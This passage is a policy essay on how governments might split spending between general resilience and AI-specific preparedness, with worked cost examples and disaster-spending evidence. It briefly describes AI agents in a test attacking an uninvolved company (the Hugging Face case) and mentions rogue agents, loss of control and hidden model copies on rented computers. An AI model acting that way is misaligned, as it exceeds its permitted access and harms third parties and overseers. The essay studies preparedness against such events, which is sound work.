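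The test was also easy in other ways. Anthropic disclosed the results openly, no attacker was using them, and the standards did not fail, so nobody had to replace anything in a hurry. If they had failed, general capacity would have mattered much more, because thousands of organisations would have had to change their software.

A harder case arose the same week. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), American officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption methods because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. How quickly governments and companies switch will be a better test of how well they can act on a warning.

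### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI because of the timing. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

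The director of national intelligence attributed one of the outages, at the National Security Agency, to urgent patching of software flaws that AI had found. Organisations have to install such patches before attackers exploit the flaws, but each patch carries a small risk of breaking something. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installed 10 a month would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one outage that month. If AI tools found more flaws and the organisation had to install 50, the chance would rise to about 39 per cent, even if its staff worked as carefully as before.

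The outages were fixed with ordinary repair work, and backup systems, spare staff and the ability to undo a bad update help with that whatever the cause. The outages are therefore some evidence that general resilience is valuable, but they barely tested AI-specific plans. They also cannot show which countries would cope best, because the best-known failures were all at American organisations.

Planners could overlook that an AI-specific measure that finds flaws faster can cause more disruption unless organisations also get better at testing and installing the repairs.

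### Exercises

None of these events required a government to order an AI system shut down, so only exercises could have tested that step. RAND's exercises were not run by a government, and they tested what advisers would recommend, not whether an agency could carry out their recommendations. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held two exercises with AI companies in 2024, which led to its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). The playbook explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. This helps them detect incidents and coordinate, but it gives no one new powers to intervene.

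A more demanding exercise would start without warning. With a developer's consent, officials could have a harmless test agent do something forbidden on the company's network, then measure how long staff took to notice, to reach someone in government, and to cut the agent off. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI needed more than a week to recognise its own agents, which gives a rough baseline for the first step. Repeating the exercise at several companies would show whether that delay was unusual, and publishing the times would make it harder for officials to fail to act on the lessons, as British officials did after their pandemic exercises.

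## How should spending be divided between general resilience and AI preparedness?

Ordinary security work stopped the Hugging Face break-in, but governments had few AI-specific means of response to compare it with. The events of 2026 are therefore not enough to determine how a finance ministry should divide new spending between general resilience and AI preparedness. In the 1970s, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky began to analyse a similar choice between preventing particular dangers and getting better at recovering from any danger.

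### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means working out what might go wrong and preventing it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that it works only if a government knows what the harm would be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience means recovering from harm and learning from it. This requires resources that are useful for many problems, such as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth and good communications.

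*Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued against requiring proof that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. The steam engine would have failed that test, and later models of a technology become safer because people learn from the faults of the first ones. A country that guards against every conceivable danger also uses up resources it would need for an unexpected one. This argument fits AI fairly well. Few people had planned for AI agents in a test to attack an uninvolved company, but when it happened to Hugging Face, the company had staff and tools it could use to respond.

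Wildavsky favored guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they occurred, because relying on resilience alone would overload a country's ability to respond. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already accepted that a society in which a slight error could cause catastrophe would need to anticipate the harms it could not recover from. They added that a society can imagine potentially limitless catastrophes, so even preparing only for unrecoverable harms could use up a budget.

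His argument also supports wealth and variety more than it supports a bigger civil service. The resources he had in mind came largely from economic growth and decentralised trial and error, and he expected large organisations to promote uniform responses that were both late and wrong. Variety could mean, for example, not running every hospital on the same AI system.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

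*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. In the paper's account, a developer builds a capability, it spreads, and someone uses it in a way that causes an initial harm and later some wider damage. Restrictions on models affect the development and spread of the capability, while adaptation addresses its harmful use and the damage that follows.

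Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training employees and limiting who can open secret files. It can reduce the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones. Bernardi and colleagues call these three kinds of measure avoidance, defence and remedy.

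They expect restrictions to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wants to keep a given capability away from terrorists therefore has to watch more people every year.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. Toner supports limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the public release of the most capable models, but not trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation indefinitely.

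A government can do more with a longer buffer. Toner described one of months or years. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, put the gap between the most advanced AI and what is publicly available at a few months at most. In that time a health ministry can install urgent security updates or bring into force an already drafted rule on screening DNA orders. A few months is too short to reform the civil service, so general capacity helps only if a country has it before the buffer begins.

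Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. The executive can restrict AI companies with a single decision, whereas resilience requires new laws, funding, cooperation between agencies, and warnings that reach schools, hospitals and small businesses. They think the United States has become bad at this kind of work after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions, and they want it to improve its ordinary policymaking. That would be worthwhile but slow. For now, a government that is bad at coordinating many organisations might get more from a few measures that need little coordination.

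These arguments mainly concern people who misuse AI. Toner excludes loss of control because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

### Resilience as a national advantage

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that resilience can also help a country compete. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, because companies are adding AI agents to systems so complex and closely connected that nobody can foresee how faults will combine. A country's net gain from AI is then the benefit minus the cost of the accidents. In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5 per cent lower accident costs eventually overtakes it.

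A slightly more resilient follower can soon overtake the leader only if accidents cancel out most of the benefits of AI. In an invented example, AI brings each country benefits of $100 billion a year, the follower starts five years after the leader, and the follower's accidents cost 5% less. If accidents cost the leader $98 billion a year, the leader gains $2 billion a year and the follower gains $6.9 billion, so the follower overtakes the leader's total about two years after starting. If accidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year, the yearly gains are $80 billion and $81 billion, and the follower needs 400 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when AI causes little damage.

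The argument is politically useful because it gives people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe a reason to invest in resilience. But it is little help in deciding how to divide money between preparing for routine accidents and preparing for catastrophes. Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme risks and warns readers not to take the paper as an argument against prevention.

### When a crisis cannot be absorbed

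The argument for putting prevention first is that resilience measures such as backup generators would be no use if AI systems took permanent control or killed most of the population. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* accepts this and agrees that prevention does the most to reduce expected harm from existential risks. But it argues that the next dollar may do more good if spent preparing for failures, because most effort so far has gone into prevention, which will sometimes fail.

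The total value of prevention differs from the value of spending slightly more on it. A hospital with ten surgeons and no soap should buy soap, even though surgery may save more lives there than soap does. Even good safeguards are also likely to fail sometimes. If they stop 99 per cent of dangerous attempts to misuse AI, and people make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

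The paper proposes a cheap first step, a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a set of scenarios. Reviewers might discover, for example, that a cloud company plans to wait for a government order while the agency expects the company to act without one. The paper concedes that organisations could file impressive plans that they cannot carry out.

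It does not estimate the return on either kind of spending, so its claim about the next dollar is a judgement. That judgement is convincing for failures that leave people time and means to respond, but it does not apply to a failure that makes any response impossible, because prevention is the only protection against it.

### A worked example

Suppose a country loses an average of $20 billion a year to ordinary crises, such as floods, epidemics and computer failures, and expects to lose $5 billion a year to AI crises. It has $1 billion to spend. These figures are invented.

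Spending the billion on general resilience would cut ordinary losses by 5 per cent, which saves $1 billion. It would also cut AI losses, but only to the extent that its benefits carry over to a new kind of crisis. That share is the transfer rate, t. The saving on AI losses, in billions of dollars, is:

0.05 × t × 5 = 0.25t

Spending the billion on AI-specific preparedness would cut AI losses by 30 per cent, but only if the crisis that comes is one the preparations were built for. The chance of that is the match probability, m. The average saving is:

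0.30 × m × 5 = 1.5m

If t is 0.5, general spending saves $1.125 billion, with $1 billion from ordinary crises and $0.125 billion from AI crises. Specific spending saves more only if m is above 0.75. AI could fail in so many ways that few planners could honestly claim a 75 per cent chance of having prepared for the right one, so general resilience looks like the better use of the money.

The answer changes if the country wants protection against AI in particular, or if it expects AI crises to cost as much as ordinary ones. In the first case, general spending prevents only $0.125 billion of AI losses, so AI-specific spending does better whenever m is above about 0.083, or one chance in twelve.

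| | AI losses of $5 billion | AI losses of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| General spending: total saving | $1.125 billion | $1.5 billion |
| General spending: saving on AI losses | $0.125 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Specific spending: saving | 1.5m billion | 6m billion |
| Specific spending saves more in total if | m is above 0.75 | m is above 0.25 |
| Specific spending saves more AI losses if | m is above 0.083 | m is above 0.083 |

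A good investment can therefore give weak protection against a particular loss. In the first column, general resilience saves more than it costs, but almost 90 per cent of the saving comes from ordinary crises such as floods. If m were 0.5, specific spending would save $0.75 billion, which is less than general resilience saves in total, but it would prevent six times as much of the AI losses. Even if the benefits of general resilience carried over completely to AI crises (t = 1), specific spending would prevent more AI losses as long as m was above about 0.17.

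Nobody has measured t or m, and both probably differ between kinds of crisis. The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that existing machinery would carry over better to a biological attack than to a loss of control, which would make t higher for the attack.

The example also makes the choice look like all or nothing, because it covers only one billion. Suppose AI losses are $20 billion and m is 0.5. The first billion of specific spending then saves $3 billion. If a second billion cut AI losses by only another 10 percentage points, it would save $1 billion, less than the $1.5 billion that a first billion of general spending would save. With two billion to spend, the country should then put one billion into each. In general, it should divide its spending so that the next billion would save the same amount either way.

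### What the example omits

The arithmetic leaves out how long each kind of spending takes to work. Suppose a programme to improve the civil service takes ten years to reduce losses, and an AI response team takes two. If a serious AI crisis comes in year five, only the team helps. The sooner a government expects such a crisis, the less it should count on general reforms it has not yet begun.

Specific plans also need capable people to carry them out. If officials carry out only half of an AI plan, its saving in the first version of the example falls from 1.5m to 0.75m, and general spending saves more in total at every possible m. This is a realistic worry, because British officials did not finish acting on many of the lessons from their pandemic exercises. An order to shut down an AI system would achieve little if the agency responsible had no engineers. Some general spending is therefore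 part of the cost of making a specific plan work.

Catastrophes are harder to budget for by comparing expected losses. If a country assumes a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe costing $100 trillion, its expected yearly losses rise by $100 billion, four times all the other losses together. If it assumes a one-in-100,000 chance, they rise by only $1 billion. A government cannot determine from evidence which probability is closer to the truth, yet its whole budget depends on which one it uses. A dollar figure also cannot adequately represent human extinction, and good years cannot offset a bad one that the country does not survive.

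A government could deal with this by setting aside a fixed budget for preventing crises it could not recover from, and dividing the rest using calculations like the one above. Wildavsky's warning about limitless nightmares still applies, so the government would have to spend the fixed budget on measures that plausibly work rather than try to prevent every danger someone can describe.

### What preparedness spending has returned

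The best evidence on the returns on preparedness spending comes from American natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal preparedness spending in each county with later damage, over five presidential election cycles ending between 1988 and 2004. When a county's preparedness spending over the previous two cycles was 1 per cent higher, its damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower. Because they looked at changes within each county, permanent differences such as being on a coast could not produce this result.

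This small percentage amounts to a large saving because damage far exceeded the preparedness budget. Total damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105 per cent of it is about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra then added the savings in later cycles, assuming an annual interest rate of 4 per cent and that the projects lose 6 per cent of their value each year. On those assumptions, a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15.

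This is an average, and they note that the next dollar would probably return somewhat less if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects. They also looked separately at spending on disaster response, such as training for emergency crews, and found no significant effect on damage. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of preparedness overall, and emergency crews may save lives without reducing the cost of repairing buildings. The result is therefore only weak evidence against spending on general resilience, which includes training crews who are useful in many emergencies.

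Newer estimates also find high returns, though they rely on models of what disasters would have cost. The National Institute of Building Sciences studied 23 years of disaster grants from three federal agencies and estimated that each dollar invested saved $6 (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Every $1 Invested in Disaster Mitigation Saves $6*, 2018). The housing department, whose grants were among those studied, contributed to the research (Insurance Journal, 2018). Returns varied by state, from just over $3 in California to nearly $7 in Kansas (Pew Charitable Trusts, *State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants*, 2019). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beyond the Payoff* (2025) also describes disaster resilience as a high-return investment, but it deserves less weight than a comparison with actual damage because it models four investment scenarios and the Chamber is a business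 lobby.

None of these figures measures what a government would gain from a better civil service or an AI response team. Most of the savings came from protecting particular places against recurring hazards, such as floods on a river that has flooded before. In the terms of the worked example, the match probability was close to 1. The returns are therefore good evidence for specific preparation against familiar dangers, but little evidence about either kind of spending on an unfamiliar one.

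Governments spend little on preparedness despite these returns. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. They estimated that about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. For each dollar of relief, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness in the cycle ending in 1988 and 5 cents in the one ending in 2004. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises later research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which suggests that voters want preparedness more than legislators think. If so, politicians could spend more on it without losing votes. It would still be harder to persuade voters to support AI preparedness than flood defences, because few of them have lived through an AI crisis.

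Spending on a new threat can also take money from preparation for others. Healy and Malhotra report that spending on natural disaster preparedness, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person in the cycle ending in 2000 to $0.53 in the next, apparently because the government had shifted its focus to terrorism. A government that cut its flood budget to pay for AI preparedness could make the same mistake and lose some general resilience.

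### How fast can capacity grow?

There is little evidence on how quickly states become more capable, and most of it is discouraging. Few economies improved significantly on the World Bank's governance scores between 2004 and 2024, although modest improvements can fail to show up in the scores and many governments may not have seriously tried. Still, a country that starts reforming its civil service now has little reason to expect a large gain until well into the 2030s.

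Narrower abilities can grow much faster. South Korea built its testing network within five years of the MERS outbreak, though it started from a strong base. Bangladesh needed 16 years after the 1991 cyclone to show how far it could reduce deaths, partly because a programme can't be tested until a storm comes. International coordination is slower. Countries' ability to carry out the International Health Regulations still lags behind their promises, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*.

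Capacity can also disappear quickly. After Congress passed a law in 2018 with large majorities from both parties, the American government created BRIC, a grant programme for disaster resilience. It cancelled the programme in April 2025 and did not restore it until March 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A local government that had planned a flood barrier around such a grant could not build it on schedule. Steady funding may therefore matter as much as the amount. A programme with many ordinary uses should have more defenders against cancellation.

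### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce losses from both ordinary and AI crises, so governments can justify them without knowing how likely an AI crisis is. Jackson calls these dual-use protections. The examples in the table draw on Jackson, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan.

| Measure | Use in ordinary crises | Use in AI crises |
|---|---|---|
| Disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment | Natural epidemics | AI-aided biological attacks |
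| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Attackers working without AI | Attackers working with AI |
| Finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids | Ordinary hackers | AI-aided cyberattacks and rogue AI agents |
| Keeping manual or older systems that work without AI | Storms and faulty updates | Shutting down an AI system that essential services use |
| Tools to isolate one customer in a data centre | A customer whose systems have been hacked | An AI agent out of control |

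In the worked example, such a measure can do better than both alternatives. Suppose it costs $1 billion and cuts ordinary losses by 3 per cent and AI losses by 15 per cent, with a match probability of 0.8 because it suits several kinds of AI crisis. If AI losses are $5 billion, it prevents $0.6 billion of ordinary losses and $0.6 billion of AI losses, or $1.2 billion in total. That total is slightly more than general spending prevents, and the reduction in AI losses is almost five times as large.

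These measures have drawbacks. Older systems need staff who remember how to use them, and Jackson accepts that running these systems alongside AI would be less efficient. Fixing software flaws faster can cause outages, as organisations found in November. Data centres would need to redesign their systems before they could isolate one customer, because operators currently find it hard to tell which customer's AI is causing trouble.

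Dual-use measures also do more against misuse than against loss of control. Inspecting an advanced AI system before release and searching rented computers for hidden copies of it would help against loss of control, but these abilities have almost no use in ordinary disasters such as floods. A government that wants them has to fund them as AI preparedness, because reducing ordinary losses will never justify the spending.

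Other gaps need legislation more than money. Jackson notes that firefighters can have the power cut to a burning building, but officials may have no clear authority to disconnect a data centre suspected of running a dangerous AI agent. Parliaments could settle who has that authority, what evidence officials need and who compensates the data centre's other customers. This would take political effort but very little of the billion, and it would take much longer during a crisis.
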